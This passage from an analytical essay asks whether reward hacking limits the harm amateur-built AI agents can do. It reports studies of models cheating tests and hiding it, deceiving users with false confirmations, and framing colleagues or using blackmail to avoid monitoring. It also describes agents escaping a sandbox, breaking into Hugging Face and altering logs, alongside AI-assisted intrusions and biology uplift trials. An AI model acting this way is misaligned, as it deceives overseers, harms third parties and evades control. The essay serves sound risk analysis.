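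A majority vote hardly changed the result on MATH-500 because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote accepted them too. Voting worked better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where taking nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of problems solved by up to 4.8 percentage points.

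*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures this overlap in a panel of nine judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation are as informative as about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Each extra judge therefore improves the odds much less than the second independent check did for the sorting programs.

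The cheapest judge for a builder is the model they already have, but it is a poor choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models as solvers and judges, measuring the gain from filtering as the highest accuracy filtering could reach minus the solver's unfiltered accuracy. The gain was smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often the judge accepted the other's mistakes. A hacked agent probably still has a lot in common with the model it came from, so the original model may not be a very independent judge either.

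### What checking costs

A builder can tell almost at once whether some outputs, such as completed sudokus, work. Lu and colleagues found that filtering outputs produced larger gains on sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact. If a check is automatic and almost never accepts a failure, even an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can be useful, and reward hacking gives little protection.

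A quick check covers only the property it tests. A program may run right away and still fail on an unusual input. Lean, a computer proof checker, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem someone had in mind. A quick check is enough for a builder only if the visible result is all they want.

Someone has to understand a contract, a medical opinion or a proof in ordinary prose to judge it. Lu and colleagues note that checking an answer to a specialist question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it. A builder without that knowledge can hire an expert, look things up or rely on AI judges with error rates like those in the table. Looking things up works for separate facts, such as the dates in a biography, but less well for a long argument in which one wrong step invalidates the conclusion. Reward hacking gives the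 most protection for outputs like these, because a fluent fake and a correct answer may look the same to the person who needs the answer.

A physical test may give a clear result but be slow, expensive or dangerous to run. Suppose an agent designs batteries that should survive a thousand charges, and 5% of the designs are good. Even with a perfect test, a builder would need 14 trials for a better-than-even chance of finding one good design, and 45 for a 90% chance. At one month per trial, 14 trials take more than a year. A trial may also fail because the builder assembled a good design badly. If that happened to half of the good designs, a better-than-even chance would take 28 trials. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate why a low success rate is a much bigger obstacle when the builder can't run hundreds of trials.

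Many projects combine these kinds of work. An agent might design a battery's chemistry and also write its control software. The builder could test the software in an afternoon but still have no quick way to tell whether the battery will last.

### Could the builder have trained with the same check?

When a task gives instant results, a builder with a good check would often have used it in training and never ended up with a hacked agent. A program that checks sudokus, for example, can score a million attempts as easily as ten. Defenders of the cap argument can point this out, but it doesn't support their argument, because the builder would then have a well-trained agent.

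For other tasks, a check may work for a few outputs but be too slow for training. Each of Wu and Tang's training runs took 51,200 attempts. At a minute each, a person would need more than 850 hours to check the attempts from one run, but only twenty minutes to check twenty finished programs.

Using the slow check only occasionally may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which researchers gave a checker an exploitable flaw and replaced it with a trusted one at regular intervals. When they used the trusted checker at every tenth step, some runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but they had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the pattern that triggered the flaw. Checking every second step in a run the size of Wu and Tang's would require 25,600 trusted verdicts.

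A check is also far more likely to fail when a builder trains a model against it than when the builder only uses it to filter outputs. Filtering doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't make fakes more common. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about 12% of the LeetCode problems and tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. If the tests had no other gaps, about 99% of the answers that passed would have been correct, even though the model could replace them. After training, the model usually replaced the tests, so they were useless as a filter.

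Filtering still leaves some pressure toward outputs that fool the judge. Zhang cites a study in which using an AI judge to pick the best of many samples inflated scores much as training against the judge did. Iyengar found that picking the answer with the highest combined score from a set of AI checkers worked well on MATH-500 but was right only about 43% of the time on GPQA, less often than filtering by a single judge's verdict.

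In one respect, filtering needs a better check than training does. According to Gupta and Joshi, when a checker's errors are random, the speed of learning depends on a − b (the Youden index), which is the rate at which the checker passes working outputs minus the rate at which it passes fake ones. For the sorting check, a − b is 0.85 when b is 5% and about 0.90 when b is 0.1%, so the two versions would train a model almost equally well. But when they are used as filters, 49% of the outputs that pass the first version work, compared with 98% for the second.

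Working outputs are hardest to separate from fake ones on tasks that need an expert, because a builder who can't recognise a good answer can't reward it in training or pick it out afterwards.

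## When is the shortcut itself what the builder wanted?

A builder only has to separate working outputs from fake ones if the fakes are useless to them. What counts as reward hacking depends on what the builder wanted, so a behaviour that ruins one builder's agent may suit another. The medical chat model that learned to agree with patients would be a bad assistant for a clinic, which needs correct diagnoses. Someone selling a worthless remedy doesn't need correct diagnoses and might prefer this model.

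Some shortcuts work only inside the training setup. Others carry over to real use without serving the builder's aim, and a few carry over and serve it. The cap argument depends on the assumption that whatever the agent learned instead of the task is worthless to the builder, which is false for this last group.

### Shortcuts that work only in training

Replacing run_tests() achieves nothing outside training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured what remains when tricks like this stop working. They trained four open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,461 hard programming problems. The training checker loaded files the model had written, so a model could make it report a pass for a wrong program. The researchers also scored the programs with a strict checker that ran each one separately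 and compared its output with the right answer.

When the prompt described the tricks, the pass rate on the leaky checker rose during training, while the pass rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. In another set of runs, the prompt didn't mention cheating, and the models knew about the testing software only from synthetic documents they had trained on earlier. All four models still learned to cheat. The two Qwen models passed the strict checker on some problems, but mostly by hard-coding the expected answers.

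A builder who wants working programs gets very little from reward-hacked agents, whatever the programs are for. The agents' tricks can also spoil the work of better models. Hu and colleagues gave other models programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had used to cheat a leaky checker, as references for new tasks. Given ten of these programs, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, but GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. The rate also depended on the trick. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 18.6% of its submissions when the programs came from Gemma-3-12B, whose usual trick looked less like ordinary test code. A builder who passes a hacked agent's code to a stronger model can't assume the stronger model will repair it.

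### Shortcuts that carry over but miss the aim

Some habits survive outside training because the type of task triggers them, even when there is no checker to fool. The model that learned to pad biographies with invented facts will probably pad them for any reader. A harmful purpose doesn't make the padding more useful, because people with harmful goals also need accurate information, as a thief planning a getaway by train needs the real timetable.

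A shortcut doesn't become useful just because the builder's goal is harmful. A builder who needs a program to run, a battery to hold its charge or a fact to be true has no more use for a fake than anyone else would. The exceptions are builders who want to make someone believe something, and builders who don't mind the agent breaking rules to reach their goal.

### Training on approval and sales

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on belief, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other language models. In one environment, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that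 the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

An agent that sends customers convincing false confirmations instead of booking their tickets does what a sham travel agency wants, because the agency intends to keep the money. The same behavior would be disastrous for a real agency, whose customers would arrive at the airport without tickets.

In another environment, users wanted support for harmful habits. The researchers described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent, and only the gullible ones rewarded the model for encouraging them. Even when gullible users were 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often changed little with training.

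A company would be horrified by this fault and would find it hard to detect. A fraudster loses little when most people turn down an offer, and so could profit from an agent that recognises the few who are credulous. In the experiment, however, the users' descriptions included signs of gullibility, which made credulous users easy to recognise. Credulous people are harder to identify in real life, and simulated users may be easier to please than real ones.

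In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training for commercial success has similar effects. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling products, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news. In the sales task, the model wrote competing pitches for 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated buyers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, commented on the pitches and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the pitch most buyers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the buyers' comments.

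El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories, and instructed them throughout to stay truthful. GPT-4o compared each message with its source, such as the product description, and flagged false or misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A 50% win rate would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models' messages equally.

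| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

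False content increased in every row but the last. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material, and another raised the death toll in a news story from 78 to 80. El and Zou report that deceptive marketing in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14.0%. That relative increase is correct, but it amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

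The increase in false content is also too small to explain most of the models' success. Even if each additional misleading pitch by Llama had turned a certain loss into a certain win, its win rate would have risen by only about 0.3 points, but it rose by 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the falsehoods, Llama improved mainly by writing more persuasive pitches that were not flagrantly false. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, which would not help a fraudster either.

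An honest seller and a fraudster would judge the same trained model differently because they want different things from a sale. The honest seller wants a customer who is still satisfied after delivery, and the decision to buy is only a proxy for that. A false claim that wins the sale leads to returns, complaints and possibly a lawsuit. The fraudster wants only the payment, so the proxy score is almost the same thing as true success, and by that standard the model has not reward hacked.

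That removes the main premise of the cap argument for this type of goal. A pitch that works on simulated buyers might still not work on people. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by asking people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated figure. This is good evidence that the gains transfer to people for a low-stakes choice between two descriptions, but nobody in the study spent money.

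A harmful builder may gain little from the accident, because someone who wants misleading advertisements can ask an open-weight model for them directly instead of waiting for training to produce a few. The experiments matter for the cap argument mainly because they show that a crude score can be good enough. An amateur who rewards whatever an audience approves of is measuring persuasion fairly accurately, even though the same score is a poor check on honesty.

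### When the shortcut is a real intrusion

Some builders don't mind how the agent gets a result. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to re-create a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and earned a high reward. OpenAI wanted the agent to practise programming, but somebody who only wanted the library would have been satisfied with the copy.

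A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

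METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructed how the agents behaved. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks.

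Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

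METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face primarily to understand how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers, while OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a primary driver. On both accounts, the agents broke into another company's systems to cheat on a test. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI reports that the agents' scores did not improve.

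The attack was a failure of the evaluation and a serious security incident for OpenAI, but much the same behaviour would have been a success for a builder who wanted to break into computer systems. The shortcut also differed in kind from those in the small-model experiments. Qwen3-4B learned to replace a function because that took less work than solving the puzzle. The OpenAI agents' shortcut required the skill that the test was supposed to measure, so it was strong evidence of ability even though it earned them nothing.

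No person chose Hugging Face as the victim, though. The agents targeted it because they thought it held clues about their test. A builder with a particular target couldn't have relied on these agents to pursue it, and might have found them spending days on the scorer instead.

An amateur's agent is also unlikely to do anything similar. The main model was an internal OpenAI research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents that drove the incident used exceptionally large amounts of computing power for reasoning. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test. The incident shows what a highly capable model's shortcut can involve, but it is little evidence of how often a homemade agent's shortcuts will be dangerous.

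Training's role is less certain than the outcome. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the training infrastructure became more common during a run that contributed to the main model, and that some of them earned reward. The company thinks this may have made the later behaviour more likely. METR could not test that explanation because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Its investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

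### Does learning to cheat change whom the agent serves?

A shortcut that is useless in itself could still affect a harmful builder by changing how the agent behaves elsewhere. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to misconduct in unrelated situations. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect from reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models by reinforcement learning on coding environments with known loopholes, then tested them on tasks unrelated to those loopholes.

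*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises results in which models that learned to reward hack also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals, tried to subvert oversight and sabotaged safety research. A builder with harmful goals would welcome the cooperation, but they also assign the agent's work and check the results, so the agent could sabotage them.

Anthropic used its own models and private training environments, so other researchers had to build substitutes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes one such effort at the UK AI Security Institute, which used four open-weight models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss. In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In others, the model learned about them beforehand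 from about 70,000 synthetic documents.

All four models learned to hack in most of the runs with prompts, but only the Olmo models did so from the documents alone. The wider misconduct was inconsistent. It was strongest in a scenario where the agent assists a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The agent can fabricate a violation and frame a colleague. Olmo 7B did so in 65% of trials in one run that used the documents and 39% in another with the same setup. The most misaligned model from the runs that used prompts alone did so in 27% of trials.

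The model that framed a colleague in 65% of trials averaged only 12.8% across the institute's tests, and the larger Olmo model trained on the documents averaged about 6%. Some of the change may not come from hacking. The smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misconduct even when the researchers trained it with the loopholes closed, and the synthetic documents alone made two models behave worse before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, the larger gpt-oss model behaved better after training than before.

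Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger open-weight model. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, using a prompt that included hints about how to pass them anyway. After only 24 training steps, the runs that learned to hack were hacking nearly every time. Misconduct rose as the hacking began, both in the framing scenario and in one where the agent could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. It did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. An amateur whose tests are full of mistakes could create similar pressure by accident, although probably without the hints.

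The effect depended on how the training prompt described the cheating. When the prompt called reward hacking acceptable, the model still hacked but scored about as well on the misconduct tests as models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the same approach in their models. Cheating can therefore lead to wider misconduct in open-weight models, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

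Asking an agent about its attitudes is a poor way to learn how it will behave. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents.

### What the builder gains and loses

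Cooperation with malicious actors is the smaller effect for a builder who has the model's weights, because such a builder can make the model willing by retraining it directly, without reward hacking. An amateur who doesn't know how to remove safeguards might gain something if reward hacking accidentally made the model willing. But the model would also tend to cheat, and its willingness might not extend to the tasks the builder cares about.

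The loss could be larger, because a builder has no easy substitute for an agent that works on the assigned task and reports honestly. Hu and colleagues checked whether the models admitted in their reasoning to the cheating in their programs. The two Qwen models hid the trick or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did so in nearly all cases. When questioned, one of the Qwen models could still identify the tricks as reward hacks but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

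No training goal rewarded these models for concealment. A builder who reads the agent's explanation instead of testing its program would often get a false idea of what the agent had done, and would have to filter out false reports as well as bad programs.

The OpenAI agents went further and tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts it examined were clearly interested in doing this, and it found alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts. But OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both organisations found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and found little or no sign that they meant to deceive people. This distinction would make no practical difference to an amateur who looks only at the score.

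Whether a hacked agent would sabotage a harmful project is harder to judge. In the framing and blackmail scenarios, the agent can gain influence or avoid being monitored by acting against people at the firm. An ordinary assignment may offer no such incentive. The experiments and the replications also don't directly test what happens when the person in charge is malicious. A model that has come to behave like a villain might help such a person willingly or cheat them as it would anyone else.

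On present evidence, the side effects of learning to cheat probably harm the builder more than they help, because a builder can easily get willingness from an open-weight model, while honest work is harder to get. This gives other people only limited protection, since an agent that drops its builder's goal may still do damage while pursuing something else. OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked a company unrelated to their assigned tasks.

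## How much harm can a partly competent agent do?

An agent that pursues its builder's goal badly can still do damage. How much depends largely on whether every step of the task has to work or one success in many attempts is enough.

### Chains of steps

Suppose an agent books a journey on ten connecting trains and gets each booking right 90% of the time. One wrong booking leaves the traveller stranded. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole journey works is only 35%. The general formula is:

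chance of finishing the chain = p^n

If a journey requires ten bookings, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time completes the journey about 90% of the time, while one that gets each right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand journeys. Small gains in reliability therefore matter a great deal on long chains of steps. If a learned shortcut cancels those gains, the builder loses more on a long chain than on a short task, so the argument that such shortcuts cap the harm an agent can do is strongest for long chains.

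The formula assumes that the agent has one try at each step. An agent that notices a wrong booking can make it again. With k tries at each step, the chance of finishing is:

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

The table applies this to a chain of ten steps.

| Success rate per try | One try per step | Two tries per step | Five tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% | 73% |
| 70% | 3% | 39% | 98% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | over 99.9% |

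An agent that almost never finishes a task will usually finish it if it gets five tries at each step. But someone has to notice each failure, which is harder when a reward-hacked agent's failures pass a check.

Some steps also allow only one try, which can happen because the attempt uses up something scarce or because a failure alerts the victim. If an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on each try has five tries at nine of the steps and one try at the tenth, it finishes 38% of the time. More tries at the other nine steps could never raise that above 50%.

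An agent is more likely to complete a chain of steps than the formula suggests if its mistakes cluster. If it handles most railways perfectly but misreads one country's timetable, all its mistakes fall on journeys through that country. In the extreme case, an agent that is right 90% of the time at each step would finish 90% of its journeys, because all its mistakes would fall in the other 10%.

### Many separate attempts

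The arithmetic is kinder to a poor agent when a single success is enough. Suppose an agent sends out 1,000 job applications, each with a 1% chance of an offer. The applicant can expect ten offers on average. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With N = 1,000 attempts, that is more than 99.99%, and even 100 attempts give a 63% chance.

This calculation also assumes that applications succeed or fail independently, and here clustered mistakes hurt the applicant. If the agent puts the wrong phone number on every application, all 1,000 fail. Suppose it has a 90% chance of making a mistake like this, and otherwise each application has a 10% chance of an offer. The average is still ten offers, but the applicant gets none at least nine times out of ten. Reward-hacked agents are especially prone to failing in the same way every time. For example, asking the hacked Qwen3-4B for another answer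 to a programming puzzle would usually have produced another fake.

When failures cluster, it also matters whether the attempts go to different targets. If 1% of employers would accept a flawed application and the rest would always reject it, sending it to 1,000 employers brings about ten offers, while sending it 1,000 times to the same employer probably brings none. An unreliable agent can therefore be much more useful to a builder who will take any victim than to one who wants to harm a particular person or organisation.

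Defenders can also react. If employers warn one another after the first 100 applications and the chance of an offer falls from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of offers from 1,000 applications drops from 10 to 1.9. Defenders who rarely notice any single attempt can still end a campaign of thousands early if they block the sender everywhere once they do. If each application has a chance p of an offer and a chance d of triggering that block, the applicant can expect p ÷ d offers over a long campaign before being blocked. With p at 1%, that is one offer if d is also 1%, and 0.2 if d is 5%.

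Being noticed is much worse for a builder if it reveals who they are. A builder who stays anonymous can start again under another name. But if each attempt carries a 0.5% chance of revealing their identity, the chance of staying anonymous through 1,000 attempts is below 1%. That risk should deter people who fear prison, but it may not deter someone the police can't reach, and it doesn't help victims the builder has already harmed.

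### What people have done with unreliable agents

Three reports of real misuse show how these calculations work out in practice. Nobody has shown that any of the agents involved had learned to reward hack, but the reports are evidence of what people can do with agents that often fail, whatever the cause.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's Claude model to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main stages.

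Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to validate its claims carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but this did not stop the group. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. Professionals could apparently supervise an unreliable agent in little time, although those minutes may not include all the checking. An amateur would probably find it harder to tell a real discovery from a worthless one.

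Some outsiders distrust Anthropic's account, which rests largely on the company's own records. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. But Anthropic sells Claude and has little reason to make up the claim that Claude invents data, so that part of the account is easier to believe.

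GTG-1002 was well funded and professional, but Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could carry out similar attacks. A case from early 2026 partly supports this warning. Between January 11 and February 18, an intruder with limited skills used commercial AI services to gain access to more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect computer networks, in over 55 countries. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the intruder was probably one person or a small group seeking money. Without AI, an operation of this size would have required a much larger and more skilled team.

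The intruder got much further into some organisations' networks, stealing complete databases of login details and targeting backups. AWS sees this as possible preparation for ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. But the intruder largely failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks, unable to adapt the AI's technically accurate commands when conditions differed from the plan. When a victim had strong defences, the intruder moved on to an easier target.

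That pattern fits an intruder who made many separate attempts and lost little when any one failed, because each victim was replaceable. AWS doesn't report how many devices the intruder tried, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Even a very low rate could have produced these 600 intrusions if the intruder tried enough devices. The lack of skill mattered much more in the longer attacks inside well-defended networks, where several difficult steps had to work in turn.

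In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported an attack tool that looks for AI models their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan attacks (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). Its instructions tell the hijacked model to find further targets, steal data and install software that generates cryptocurrency for the attackers. They allow the model up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

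If all 100,000 steps had to succeed, even an agent with a 99.99% chance of completing each one would finish only about once in 22,000 runs. The design makes sense only if it consists of many short attempts, most of which can fail. The attackers also have little reason to limit the failures, because the owner of the hijacked model pays for the computing power.

Symantec's evidence shows what the attackers wanted the tool to do, not how well it works. The researchers captured the instructions with a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that the decoy didn't run the attackers' tools. Symantec doesn't say how many victims the tool compromised, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside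 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most had nothing to do with running this tool. Symantec's researchers consider none of the techniques new, but they are worried because a single agent combines them, which lowers the skill an attacker needs.

In all three cases, the operators used models that other people had trained, so someone whose own training run fails could still try the same approach with an existing model. The cases are much weaker evidence about whether a homemade agent would do as well. Professionals trained Claude and the other commercial models, and an amateur's reward-hacked model could fail far more often or in the same way every time.

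### Trials with novices in biology

Computer intrusion suits an unreliable agent because failed attempts are easy to repeat in software. Laboratory work is slower, and often every step in a sequence must succeed. Researchers have studied whether AI helps novices with biology because they fear it could help untrained people produce biological weapons.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the skills of concern. Random assignment gave 77 participants access to both the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

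Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small (p = 0.76). But with only nine completions, the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

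Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis combining the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

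These results also show that partial competence is often not enough to complete a chain of tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% completed one of the core tasks, but only 5.2% completed all three. If the three tasks had been equally difficult and independent, a 37% success rate on each would have produced the 5.2% figure. Help that gets more people through the early steps may therefore do little to increase the number who finish.

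A computer-based study found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had also answered four of the question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

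The study had only 57 participants. Ten without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a science or engineering background and typically did one programming task each. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort. The effect is still large enough that such problems probably don't explain all of it.

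The studies reached different results partly because they gave people different tasks. A novice answering a written question can pass on the model's answer, and models working alone often scored higher than the novices they assisted. In a laboratory, the person has to follow the advice by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues also found that in one laboratory task, the models frequently gave wrong information, and participants with AI asked for the correct materials about as often as those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

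The two studies also scored participants differently. Each correct answer raised a participant's accuracy in the computer-based study, but the main result in the laboratory study counted only people who completed the whole sequence. The same increase in ability could therefore look large in one study and not show up in the other.

The benefit of AI can also be hard to find in tasks that don't involve laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked non-experts to write attack plans involving four types of weapon, and experts graded the plans. AI sometimes helped participants write instructions that the graders rated as highly as an expert's. Yet the researchers confirmed a material benefit for only one type of weapon, which was not biological. This may be because the graders judged whether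 a whole plan could work, so a good answer to one part couldn't make up for a serious gap elsewhere.

AI may help more with shorter laboratory tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten people attempted a task lasting about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large in its favour would still arise about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. As expected, a second attempt raised the totals in both groups, to four with AI and to two or three without. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the second group.

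Both the 153-person trial and the computer-based study used models from 2025. The results could now understate what AI can do for novices, because newer models may make fewer mistakes and people may learn to use them better. They could just as easily overstate how much an amateur's reward-hacked agent would help, because participants in both studies had the best models from several leading companies and could switch between them when one gave a poor answer. A builder who relied on one reward-hacked agent would have neither advantage.

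### Does failure protect other people?

Failures hampered the operators in these cases. GTG-1002 had to check Claude's claims, and the FortiGate intruder abandoned attacks on well-defended networks. Carelessness also exposed two of the operations. The FortiGate intruder left attack plans and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, which let Amazon's investigators reconstruct the campaign. The people behind the tool that Symantec found sent their full instructions to a decoy.

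These examples probably make unskilled attackers look easier to catch than they are. Investigators learned about both operations because the attackers were careless, and more careful attackers may have escaped notice. Exposure also came too late for the owners of more than 600 devices. When the intruder gave up on a difficult target, only that target's owner was safer, because the intruder could still attack easier ones.

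A malfunction can also do damage that the attacker didn't intend. The security company Sysdig documented such a case in Clark's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), named after the attacker. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reports that a language model planned and carried out the attack, adapting it along the way. According to The Decoder's *Jadepuffer is the first agentic ransomware operation*, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration entries, deleted the original tables and left a ransom note. But it displayed the decryption key only once and never saved it, so paying the ransom would not have brought the data back.

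The attack destroyed data, but the attacker probably couldn't have collected the money demanded. The payment address in the note was a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, according to Forkast. Sysdig thinks the agent probably reproduced it from its training data, although a person may have put it there as a placeholder.

How far the agent acted alone is open to dispute. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) cites an analyst at the security company Expel who says a human operator still directed the model. The analyst also thinks the operator looked distinctly unskilled, given the lost key and the missing means of payment. If that is right, the case is close to the one that matters here, where a person with little expertise relies on an agent without checking its work.

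When a login failed, the same agent diagnosed the problem and sent a corrected command 31 seconds later. That failure was immediately obvious, but losing the key didn't stop the encryption, so nothing prompted the agent to try again. Retrying makes an unreliable agent more effective only at steps where failures are visible. If a problem appears only when a victim tries to recover the data, it is too late to fix.

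An agent's failure protects the victim only if it comes before the harm. Suppose an operation has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, with the damage at the fourth step and the payment at the tenth. The attack harms the victim in 66% of attempts but pays the attacker in only 35%, so in 31% of attempts the victim suffers and the attacker earns nothing. If the damage came at the tenth step, the victim would suffer in only 35% of attempts. Failure therefore protects people best when the harm comes at the end of a long chain of steps, as it would with most weapons, though an accident along the way could still injure people nearby.

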